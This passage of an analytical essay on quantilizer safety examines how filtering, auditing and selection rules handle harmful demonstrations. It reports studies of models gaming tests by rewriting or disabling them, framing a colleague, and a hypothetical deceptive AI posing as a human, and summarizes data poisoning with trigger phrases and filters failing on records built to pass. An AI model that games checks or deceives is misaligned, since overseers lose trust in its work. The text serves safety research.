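A designer who selects first starts with ε harmful and q − ε benign probability, as long as ε is below q. Filtering the selection then gives

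harmful share = ε(1 − ρ) / [ε(1 − ρ) + (q − ε)(1 − φ)]

If ε is q or more, the selection contains nothing benign, so any demonstration that survives the filter is harmful.

The designer can also refill the selection after filtering it, by taking the next-ranked demonstrations and filtering those too until the selection is back to its intended size. This gives the same result as filtering first. If the quantilizer is to keep 100 demonstrations, both procedures return the 100 best-scoring ones that pass the filter, but refilling avoids inspecting demonstrations that rank too low to matter. The results match only if both procedures use the same filter and final number, and the filter assesses each demonstration on its own. A filter that looks for odd patterns across a whole dataset may give different results on a small selection.

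The next table applies this to a record of 10,000 demonstrations, with q = 1 per cent, ρ = 90 per cent and φ = 0. Filtering first and refilling both leave 100 demonstrations.

| Procedure | Harmful if ε = 0.1% | Harmful if ε = 0.5% | Harmful if ε = 2% | Demonstrations inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 |
| Filter, then select | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10,000 |
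| Select, then filter | 1 of 91 (1.1%) | 5 of 55 (9.1%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 100 |
| Select, filter and refill | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 109, 145 or 280 |

(The formula for filtering first gives 20.4 per cent in the last case, because 1 per cent of the cleaned record is slightly fewer than 100 demonstrations.)

At ε = 0.1 per cent, the order hardly matters. At 0.5 per cent, filtering after selection without refilling leaves almost twice the harmful share that filtering first does, because the 45 demonstrations that the filter removes are not replaced with benign ones. At 2 per cent, filtering after selection leaves ten demonstrations, all harmful, because selection discards all 9,800 benign demonstrations before the filter removes 90 per cent of those selected.

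Refilling gives the same result as filtering first, but requires inspecting less than 3 per cent of the record. A designer who already has a ranking and a fixed filter therefore has little reason to run the filter over the rest of the record.

### Gaps in the selection

Leaving the gaps unfilled also weakens Taylor's cost bound. If only 55 of the 10,000 demonstrations remain, the agent takes each of them about 182 times as often as the demonstrators did, instead of 100 times. If ten remain, the factor is 1,000. Any harm that the filter can't recognize grows by the same factor, including harm from demonstrations that everyone considers benign. Refilling the selection to 100 demonstrations brings the factor back down to 100.

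False removals can have the same effect when the designer filters first. Suppose the filter mistakenly removes half of all benign demonstrations. At ε = 0.5 per cent, the cleaned record has 4,980 demonstrations, and the top 1 per cent is about 50. Five of these are harmful, so the harmful share is 10 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The designer can avoid this by always keeping the top 100 demonstrations, but the quantilizer then goes further down the ranking, so the average proxy reward falls.

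The agent could also do nothing when the filter rejects the action it has drawn. With ε = 2 per cent, it would then take a harmful action 10 per cent of the time and do nothing the other 90 per cent. That is half the risk of filtering first, and no action exceeds the cap. But an agent that is idle so often is useful only where inaction does little harm, or where a person can take over.

Ren and colleagues tried something close to refilling on their insecure-code pool, where the DEITA selector had kept every harmful record. They selected the same number of records again, but required each one to rank well under a second selector too. The new selection contained no harmful records. With false facts, the same approach reduced the amplification factor from 3.59 to 0.67, which leaves some harmful records in place. They chose the second selector because its ranking differed most from the original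 selector's, and found that an arbitrary second selector didn't reliably make the selection safe.

### How much better must the later filter be?

So far we have assumed that the filter works equally well at both stages. In practice, a designer would have more time per demonstration after selection, so the later filter could have higher recall. Let m₁ be the share of harmful demonstrations that the early filter misses, and m₂ the share that the later one misses. Assume that neither filter removes harmless demonstrations, and that when filtering comes first, selection keeps a fixed number of demonstrations.

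Filtering first leaves a harmful share of εm₁/q. Filtering afterwards without refilling leaves εm₂/(εm₂ + q − ε). The later filter gives the lower share when

m₂ < m₁(q − ε)/(q − εm₁)

The table gives the recall that the later filter has to exceed when q is 1 per cent.

| Contamination rate ε | If the early filter's recall is 50% | If the early filter's recall is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52.6% | 90.9% |
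| 0.5% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.9% | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% or more | Cannot win | Cannot win |

At ε = 0.5 per cent, the later filter can miss only about half as many harmful demonstrations as the early one. As ε approaches q, the later filter has to be almost perfect. Once ε reaches q, even a later filter with perfect recall leaves an empty selection.

Refilling removes this disadvantage. The harmful share is then εm₂/q, so filtering after selection is better whenever the later filter has higher recall than the earlier one. A later filter with 99 per cent recall would reduce the harmful share to 0.5 per cent at ε = 0.5 per cent, and to 2 per cent at ε = 2 per cent.

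### What closer inspection buys

If a company can pay for 100 hours of review, reviewers can spend 36 seconds on each of 10,000 demonstrations, or about 41 minutes on each of the 145 that refilling requires at ε = 0.5 per cent. The longer review gives them time to call the supplier about a payment instead of only checking that it has the right signatures.

The saving is largest when the aim is to certify that the harmful share is low. If a fraction p of demonstrations is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives n·p ≈ 3, so a reviewer who finds no harm in n checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect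 that never appeared in a drug's trials.

A reviewer needs about 300 clean checks of selected demonstrations to certify that at most 1 per cent of the selection is harmful. Certifying this from the base data takes more checks, because the reviewer has to allow for every harmful demonstration clearing the cutoff. With q = 1 per cent, the contamination rate in the base data must then be at most 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 clean checks to certify. At two minutes per check, auditing the selection takes 10 hours and auditing the base data takes 1,000. In general, auditing the base data takes 1/q times as many checks.

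The reviewer needs 300 checks when the selection is large, or when a learned base policy can supply as many selected actions as the reviewer wants. For a selection of only 100 recordings, 78 clean checks without repeats are enough to certify that at most one is harmful, because if two were harmful, the checks would have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing both. With so few recordings, though, the reviewer may as well check them all.

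A clean audit of the selected demonstrations is valid only for the ranking and the q used to select them. If the designer changes the proxy reward, different demonstrations will rank highest and the designer will have to start the audit again. The 30,000 checks of the base data would remain valid for any proxy reward and for any q of 1 per cent or more.

Both figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every harmful demonstration they check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless we know how thorough the search was. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful demonstrations, the limit doubles to 6/n, and the audit of the selection needs 600 checks. Li and colleagues measured a 7 per cent detection rate for an automatic classifier on records rewritten to score well. At that rate, the audit would need about 4,300 checks. If the reviewer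 cannot recognize a certain kind of harm, no number of checks will rule it out.

### Average recall is the wrong measure

All the calculations above assume that a filter catches high-ranked and low-ranked harmful demonstrations equally often. Real filters may not, and only harmful demonstrations above the cutoff can reach the agent.

Suppose a record of 10,000 demonstrations contains 100 harmful ones. Ninety are plain vandalism and rank near the bottom, while ten exploit the score and rank at the very top. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top 100, so on the uncleaned record it is harmful 10 per cent of the time. Suppose the designer instead first applies a filter with 90 per cent recall, which misses ten harmful demonstrations, and then keeps the top 100 of what remains.

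| Which ten the filter misses | Average recall | Recall at the top | Harmful share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten acts of vandalism | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Nine acts of vandalism and one exploit | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| All ten exploits | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, the filter removed 90 harmful demonstrations and made no difference to the agent. A filter that removed only the ten exploits would have an average recall of 10 per cent and would make the agent completely safe.

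The last row is also the most likely pattern when the filter and the proxy reward score demonstrations in similar ways. Harmful demonstrations reach the top through high proxy reward. If that same quality helps them pass the filter, the filter will miss the harmful demonstrations that selection amplifies and remove those that selection would have discarded anyway.

Li and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference can be. The classifier LlamaGuard flagged 87 per cent of the openly harmful records and 7 per cent of the rewritten ones, so its recall on an equal mix of the two would be 47 per cent. The strictest quality filter they tested would remove all the openly harmful records from that mix but keep at least 91 of every 100 rewritten ones. LlamaGuard's recall on the remaining records would be at most 7 in 91, or about 8 per cent. It also flagged none of the 300 other planted records,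 which were ordinary-looking human-written records or adaptations of them.

### Do filters and proxies share their mistakes?

Designers now often use language models both to score outputs and to screen them, so a filter and a proxy may share blind spots even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher among models that were individually accurate, and among those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Replacing a weak filter with a stronger model may therefore raise its average recall but also make its mistakes more like the proxy's.

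It is less clear whether buying the filter from another company helps. The higher correlation within each developer's models suggests it would help somewhat. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested language models as judges on several sets of human preferences, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Spending more effort on each item may not help either, which weakens the argument for closer review afterwards. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to make grading decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Combining the two in a cascade, in which one judge passes some of its cases to another, brought only small gains. The judges graded work against a rubric rather than looking for malice,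 so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, 41 minutes of review is much better than 36 seconds only if the reviewer uses the time to find evidence that didn't go into the score.

The hidden tests in *X-Coder* caught nearly all of the cheating by running each program on inputs that the sample cases didn't include. Phoning a supplier to confirm an invoice is a similar check, because perfect paperwork doesn't help a fraudster pass it.

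Adding more filters of the same type has a limited effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several evaluators suppresses the errors unique to each but not the errors they share. It recommends measuring how much their errors overlap on outputs the optimized system can produce, instead of assuming that models with different names make independent errors. For a quantilizer, those outputs are the demonstrations above the cutoff.

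### Measured recall on data made to pass

Filters work very well against crude harm. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on fine-tuning data. A language-model judge removed all harmful records from five control datasets, with false-removal rates between 0 and 6 per cent. In two of those datasets, the harm was a covert code, and the judge had been given the codebook.

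The same kinds of filter failed almost completely on records the researchers had already screened to look innocent. These records came from a model instructed to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, with every detectable reference to the target removed. The table gives the range of recall across four targets.

| Filter | Recall when the defender doesn't know the attack | Recall when the defender knows the attack and the target |
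|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% | 4.3–5.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 1.4–5.8% |

A recall of 5 per cent can't be interpreted without the false-removal rate. Filtering multiplies the ratio of harmful to benign demonstrations by (1 − ρ)/(1 − φ), where ρ is the recall and φ is the false-removal rate, so a filter with equal rates leaves the harmful share unchanged, however much data it removes. On clean data, the word-frequency filter built without knowledge of the attack removed 3.6 per cent of records, and the corresponding judge removed 7.8 per cent. That judge was therefore more likely to discard a clean record than a harmful one, and on a mixed pool it would have raised the harmful-to-benign ratio by about 7 per cent.

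Part of this failure comes from the experiment's design. Draganov and colleagues used the same language model to screen the records and then to judge them, so the judge saw mostly records it had already passed. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a supplier who knows which filter the designer will use, but a poor guide to how a different judge would do. The signal was also faint for other methods. A separate classifier, trained on examples of the harmful records, had only about 30 per cent accuracy in sorting records into five classes (clean or one of the four targets), where guessing would give about 20 per cent. The records looked harmless to the researchers, who didn't formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

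These records are also unusual harmful demonstrations because an agent that took just one of the actions, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, would do no damage. The bias appears only in a model trained on many of them, so the result is a warning mainly for designers who plan to train a base policy on the data. Fraudulent payments and skipped checks, by contrast, each do damage individually and usually leave some trace outside the record.

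A simpler filter did no better in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), an experiment on records that teach a model to refuse certain requests. The filter removes the records with the highest loss, which are those the model being trained predicts worst. Of the 10,000 training records, 1 per cent were harmful. The filter removed half of all records but only 48 per cent of the harmful ones. That would leave about 52 harmful records among 5,000, raising the contamination rate slightly, from 1 to 1.04 per cent. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* suggests that the model already knew how to refuse, so these records were not hard to predict.

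High false-removal rates are common too, at least for images. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, reports that filters that start without any trusted information tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the harmful part. Filters that compare the data with verified clean examples need enough of those examples. One such method starts with 10,000 verified images, 20 per cent of its training data, and its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5 per cent.

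These measurements all come from training data for language or image models, and none gives a filter's recall on recorded human actions above a quantilizer's cutoff.

### Choosing the order

A designer with a fixed proxy reward, a finite record and one filter should select first, then filter and refill. This gives the same result as filtering everything first, and the time saved can go into better checks. Filtering after selection without refilling is reasonable only when the contamination rate is known to be far below q, or when the agent can safely do nothing.

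Cleaning the whole record is worth the effort when several quantilizers with different proxy rewards will use it, or when the designer will train a base policy on it before selection. It is also worthwhile when a common kind of harm can be detected by a test that is easy to run and fairly accurate, because removing that harm early saves later reviewers time.

With ε = 2 per cent and q = 1 per cent, an early filter with 90 per cent recall leaves 20 harmful demonstrations among the 100 selected. If a later review also has 90 per cent recall, and its misses are unrelated to the filter's, two harmful demonstrations remain after the review and refilling. If the review misses whatever the filter missed, all 20 remain. Doing both therefore helps to the extent that the two checks use different evidence, and running the same classifier again adds nothing.

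A close review of the selection can also improve the early filter. *SAGE* points out that expert inspection produces verified examples of both harmful and clean data, but existing defences keep only one of the two. The harmful demonstrations that reviewers find above the cutoff are the ones the early filter missed and the proxy reward favoured, so they are the most useful examples for correcting either the filter or the reward. The designer should still hold some back to measure recall above the cutoff, because testing the filter on examples used to correct it would overstate its recall.

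## Does a policy trained on cleaned data stay clean?

A quantilizer that draws from a finite set of recordings can't take an action that a filter has deleted, but a learned base policy generates its own actions and can still produce a deleted one. The share of training demonstrations that are harmful (the data rate) may therefore differ from the share of the trained policy's actions that are harmful (the learned rate). Taylor's bound applies to the distribution that the quantilizer samples from, so for a learned policy the contamination rate ε in the bound is the learned rate.

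### What accurate imitation rules out

Developers usually train an imitator to minimize log loss, the average of −log π(a) over the demonstrated actions, where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies. A perfect imitator of perfectly cleaned data would have a learned rate of zero for malicious actions, but real training does not reach zero.

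If the data contain no harmful demonstrations and the policy gives harmful actions a total probability of δ, at most 1 − δ is left for the actions the demonstrators took. This raises the loss by at least −log(1 − δ), which is roughly δ when δ is small. A policy whose loss is κ above the minimum can therefore give harmful actions a probability of at most 1 − e^−κ. The table shows how much harm this allows, with κ measured per action in natural logarithms.

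| Loss above the minimum (κ) | Highest possible learned rate | Highest harmful share at q = 10% | Highest harmful share at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 10% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% | 100% |

These are worst cases, since an imitator probably puts most of its stray probability on harmless mistakes. But a designer can't rule them out by checking the loss, because the lowest achievable loss depends on how unpredictable the demonstrators were. Nobody knows that exactly, so an excess of 0.001 would be very hard to detect.

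### What earlier training supplies

Most designers would start from a language model already trained on an enormous body of text, and the cleaned demonstrations would be a small final part of the policy's training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful behaviour can come from pretraining. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and identified a feature they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers without any harmful fine-tuning.

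They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on benign data written by people. After 5 to 10 training steps, the model became mildly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already suggested suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning on benign human data made this more common. Cleaning the fine-tuning data was unlikely to have prevented either result, because the data was already benign.

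Harmful material in the earlier text can have an effect even when it is extremely rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

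Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned records, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed the attack's success rate.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that cleaning would stop the attack only once the number of poisoned documents fell below a threshold, though they didn't test a filter. Removing half of 500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which is still enough for the attack. Removing 80 per cent leaves 100, which is too few. The earlier filter arithmetic, in which halving the harmful demonstrations roughly halves the risk, doesn't apply to this kind of learning.

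### How far do a few bad examples spread?

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues measured how much bad data this takes by varying the share of bad records in training sets of 6,000. Models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

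Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in four fields. Noticeable moral misalignment appeared only when more than 75 per cent of the records were wrong, and it never appeared for code. The paper contradicts itself about smaller shares. Its abstract says that 10 to 25 per cent of incorrect data leaves moral alignment intact, while its discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs.

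A designer shouldn't use any of these thresholds in the cost bound, because they apply to answers outside the training domain. If 5 per cent of coding demonstrations are insecure, an accurate imitator will write insecure code about 5 per cent of the time, even if it answers questions about ruling the world well.

The thresholds also depend on how testers phrase their questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 recipes, of which 10, 20 or 30 per cent were harmful fish recipes and the rest were benign recipes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions at any of these shares, but they gave some to questions with cues related to fish or the sea, and did so more often as the harmful share rose.

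Adding clean data may therefore confine bad behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing unrelated chat data with harmful advice reduced misalignment slightly at best. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misaligned behaviour to individual training examples and found that sorting them into benign and malign is too simple to explain which ones cause it. A filter that relies on those labels may miss some influential examples.

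### When selection brings out what testing missed

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied cheating that was barely visible until they trained their models on a proxy reward. The models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle spread over two program files, one containing the answer and the other testing it. The proxy rewarded a model for passing the test, which it could also do by rewriting the test or changing the puzzle.

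The models' training data came from about 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which only the 15,599 that passed were kept. This filter used the same proxy, so it removed honest failures and kept solutions that passed by cheating. About 1.2 per cent of the remaining solutions, or roughly 190, were cheats.

After fine-tuning on this set, the models almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning on the proxy then raised the cheating rate to 96 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning even without seeing o4-mini's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, cheated on about 60 per cent of puzzles by changing the target number. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the solutions, almost always disabled the test instead. Deleting every demonstration of a disabled test would not stop a model from learning to change the target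 number.

A quantilizer selects from a fixed policy and doesn't retrain it, so the 96 per cent doesn't carry over. Cheats and correct solutions also earn the same proxy reward here, which means that a quantilizer would choose between them in proportion to their base probabilities. If the policy solves a puzzle honestly in a fraction s of attempts and cheats in a fraction h, the harmful share among the passing attempts is

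h/(h + s)

With h = 1 per cent, this is 2 per cent for a puzzle that the policy solves half the time and 91 per cent for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Selection is therefore most dangerous on the hardest tasks, where a designer has the most to gain from it.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in sets of 2,000 records. The table gives approximate cheating rates after reinforcement learning.

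| Cheats among 2,000 records | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 200 or 400 (10% or 20%) | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

They conclude that the share of harmful records matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number matters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because in a dataset of fixed size the number rises with the share. A test would have to add clean records while keeping the number of harmful ones constant, as Souly and colleagues did.

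It is less certain that learned cheating leads to other kinds of harm. A 2025 Anthropic study reported strong and consistent misalignment in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. None of them removes cheating episodes from existing data, so they don't show how well filtering works.

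Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got open models to cheat consistently, but misalignment varied widely. In the listed runs of one test, models framed a colleague for a compliance violation between 0 and 71 per cent of the time.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread from cheating on coding tasks to misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B. Misalignment did not increase when they fixed the tasks so that cheating was impossible. They then trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as acceptable, to try to break the link. The model endorsed this view when questioned, but after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in each run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.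 Asking a policy about its behavior therefore can't replace sampling that behavior.

### Clean outcomes from a bad source

A model can still learn something harmful from data after a filter has removed every harmful outcome. The forum post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one wrong test case, so a program could pass every test only by treating some inputs as special cases. When the prompt encouraged this, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time. The experimenters drew ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 records.

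They trained the model on these records both with and without the encouraging prompt. With the prompt, cheating on new problems fell, so the filter worked. Without it, cheating rose, even though every recorded solution was honest. The likely reason is that the records included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32 per cent included an intention to pass them. Training without the prompt probably taught the model to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to.

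The effect depended on how often a model cheated to begin with. GPT-4o cheated more after training without the prompt, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. All three still cheated more than when the prompt stayed in.

Human records could cause a similar problem. At the support desk, a designer might delete every ticket that staff closed without reading but keep the notes staff wrote while their pay depended on closing tickets.

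Sometimes the filtered data contain no visible trace of the behaviour. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with a preference generates data unrelated to it, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the preference. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with number sequences. They told the teacher to love a particular animal or person, collected 30,000 sequences, kept only those made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained the student on 10,000 of them.

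One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on ordinary number sequences. On the panda data, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50. The effect on students was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

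Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small addition to the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the prompt used in training, and in 13 per cent with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues doesn't rule out this explanation, because it used LoRA too.

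The evidence on natural language is also mixed. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned preferences from faithful paraphrases that had passed strict content filters, but only two of five preferences transferred strongly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new tasks and a method that identifies and prevents it without harming task performance. Repeated rounds of training don't seem to make the problem worse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed seven traits through a series of models, and the traits faded or held steady except in rare runs where the model's writing also deteriorated.

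Teachers and students in the replications start from the same model, so there is little reason to expect subliminal learning from purely human demonstrations. It becomes a concern if a designer fills gaps in the human demonstrations with examples written by a model.

### The argument over quantilizing a language model

A forum exchange under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concerns this kind of policy. The post suggests prompting a language model to describe how a good and capable person would accomplish a task, then selecting among its answers. It warns that the model may instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. Stronger selection also favours answers that imitate more capable people, whose mistakes can do more damage. For example, a brilliant biologist could invent something that makes pandemics likelier. Stronger selection can also pick answers that imitate less probable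 authors, one of which could be a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist.

The commenter who worried more about an unsafe training distribution replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, as long as the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need strong selection.

In a single choice, a 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the rate of any behaviour by at most 100. Training changed the rate of naming Trump by a factor of about 1,300, with data that looked the same. For moderate selection, this supports the commenter's priority. The post's concern matters more as q shrinks or, as shown earlier, when the agent selects at every step.

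The commenter also suggested that, if safety were already solved, training a student on filtered data would avoid the compute needed to draw many samples. That condition is essential because in the experiment with 146 honest solutions, a student trained in much the same way, on selected model outputs, cheated more than before.

Another commenter proposed training a model on its own output, so that its concept of good biology research improves gradually and the designer never has to ask for an extreme. The poster found this only slightly reassuring, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

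### Which rate belongs in the bound?

The designer should use an upper confidence limit on the learned rate, estimated from the policy's own outputs before selection. Multiplying the data rate by a fixed safety factor can't reliably give this limit. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, 1.2 per cent of the data showed cheating, but the fine-tuned models hardly cheated. In the subliminal learning experiments, the filtered data never mentioned the preference, but some student models expressed it most of the time.

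Suppose cleaning reduces the share of tickets closed unread in the support desk record from 1 to 0.1 per cent. If the trained policy matched that lower rate, a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent would select harmful responses at most 10 per cent of the time. The designer draws 3,000 responses from the policy, and reviewers find that 15 close the ticket unread. This gives an estimated rate of 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.77 per cent. The harmful share after selection could therefore be as high as 77 per cent, and keeping it to 10 per cent requires a q of at least 7.7 per cent.

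The sampled responses must come from the prompts and settings that the policy will be used with. Even the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model varies its answers, can change the rate. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles when it always gave its most likely answer, and on 85 per cent with ordinary random sampling. Any further training also makes the estimate out of date. Wang and colleagues used a small amount of correct health advice to reduce misalignment to 0.5 per cent in a model trained on insecure code. That is a large improvement for an ordinary assistant, but a 0.01-quantilizer could raise the rate to 50 per cent.

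An average over all prompts can hide a higher rate on one kind of prompt. If refund requests are 5 per cent of tickets, and the policy closes 2 per cent of them unread but never does this with other tickets, its average rate is only 0.1 per cent. But a 0.01-quantilizer that selects separately for each ticket could close every refund request unread. The designer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of request that could plausibly matter.

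Sampling can't usefully estimate how often a planted trigger will appear, because the phrase may never occur in 3,000 ordinary tickets and the person who planted it can use it at will. Knowing where the training data came from offers some protection. The early rise in the toxic persona feature suggests that monitoring internal features might help too.

A filter on the policy's outputs avoids much of the uncertainty about training, because it can reject a harmful action whether it came from the demonstrations, the pretraining text or neither. The hidden tests in *X-Coder* worked this way. The designer can then sample the actions that pass the filter and use the rate of harmful ones in the bound, as long as the reviewers can recognize harm that the filter misses. If the policy has learned a much higher rate of harmful actions than the demonstrations contain, cleaning the demonstrations further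 is unlikely to lower it.

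## Can a different selection rule limit the amplification?

Besides cleaning the demonstrations or filtering the outputs, a designer can change the rule that selects actions. But by Taylor's optimality theorem, if the designer knows only the average hidden cost over the base distribution, no rule achieves more proxy reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case cost. To do better, the designer needs to know more, such as where in the ranking the harm lies.

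### Why the quantilizer is hard to beat

The proof uses Taylor's imaginary opponent, who puts all of the hidden cost on the action whose probability a rule raises by the largest factor. So if the average hidden cost is at most k, a rule that keeps its worst-case hidden cost at or below k/q can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely.

A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy reward possible within that limit, because it already gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Moving any of that probability to a lower-scoring action would reduce the average. Carey notes, in restating the theorem, that a rule has no worst-case limit if it sometimes takes an action no demonstrator took.

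At the support desk, a quantilizer with q = 10 per cent adapts a template 90 per cent of the time, closes the ticket unread 10 per cent of the time, and averages 11.1 tickets per hour. If the designer bans closing tickets unread and applies the same q to the remaining actions, the agent adapts a template 90 per cent of the time, writes a full answer otherwise, and averages 8.7. Neither rule makes any action more than ten times as likely as in the demonstrations. By the theorem's standard the second rule is worse, because it has the same worst-case harm and a lower score. Yet it avoids the hidden harm that the quantilizer does one time in ten, but only because the designer knew which action was harmful.

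The proof also shows why a quantilizer draws at random. An agent that always took the action at the 99th percentile of 10,000 equally likely demonstrations would avoid the highest-ranked actions, but it would make that action 10,000 times as likely as it was among the demonstrations.

### Discarding the very top

If the worst actions have the highest scores, a designer could discard the best-scoring share δ of the base distribution and keep the next q. The cap of 1/q stays the same. If harmful demonstrations fill the very top of the ranking, the harmful share falls to

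max(0, ε − δ)/q

If they sit just below the cut, they all survive and the share is still ε/q. (Both formulas assume that the surviving harmful demonstrations fit into the selected fraction.)

The table applies this to the record of 10,000 demonstrations with ten harmful ones, always keeping 100.

| Top demonstrations discarded | Ranks kept | Harmful share if the ten rank 1st to 10th | Harmful share if the ten rank 101st to 110th |
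|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–100 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 6–105 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 11–110 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 101–200 | 0% | 10% |
| 110 | 111–210 | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, trimming made a safe quantilizer unsafe. To use this rule, the designer must therefore know that the malicious demonstrations score higher than everything worth keeping, and roughly how common they are.

Trimming lowers proxy reward only slightly. If scores follow a bell curve and q = 1 per cent, the average selected score without trimming is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Discarding the top 0.1 per cent first lowers it to about 2.56, and discarding the top 1 per cent lowers it to about 2.18.

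The earlier point about chains of 99th-percentile actions came from a forum discussion that began when someone asked why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the 99th-percentile action. One answer was that trimming is fine for a single choice if most of the risk of disaster comes from actions that score at the 99.99th percentile but are actually bad, and if a 99th-percentile action is good enough. Trimming suits a robot stacking blocks much better than curing cancer.

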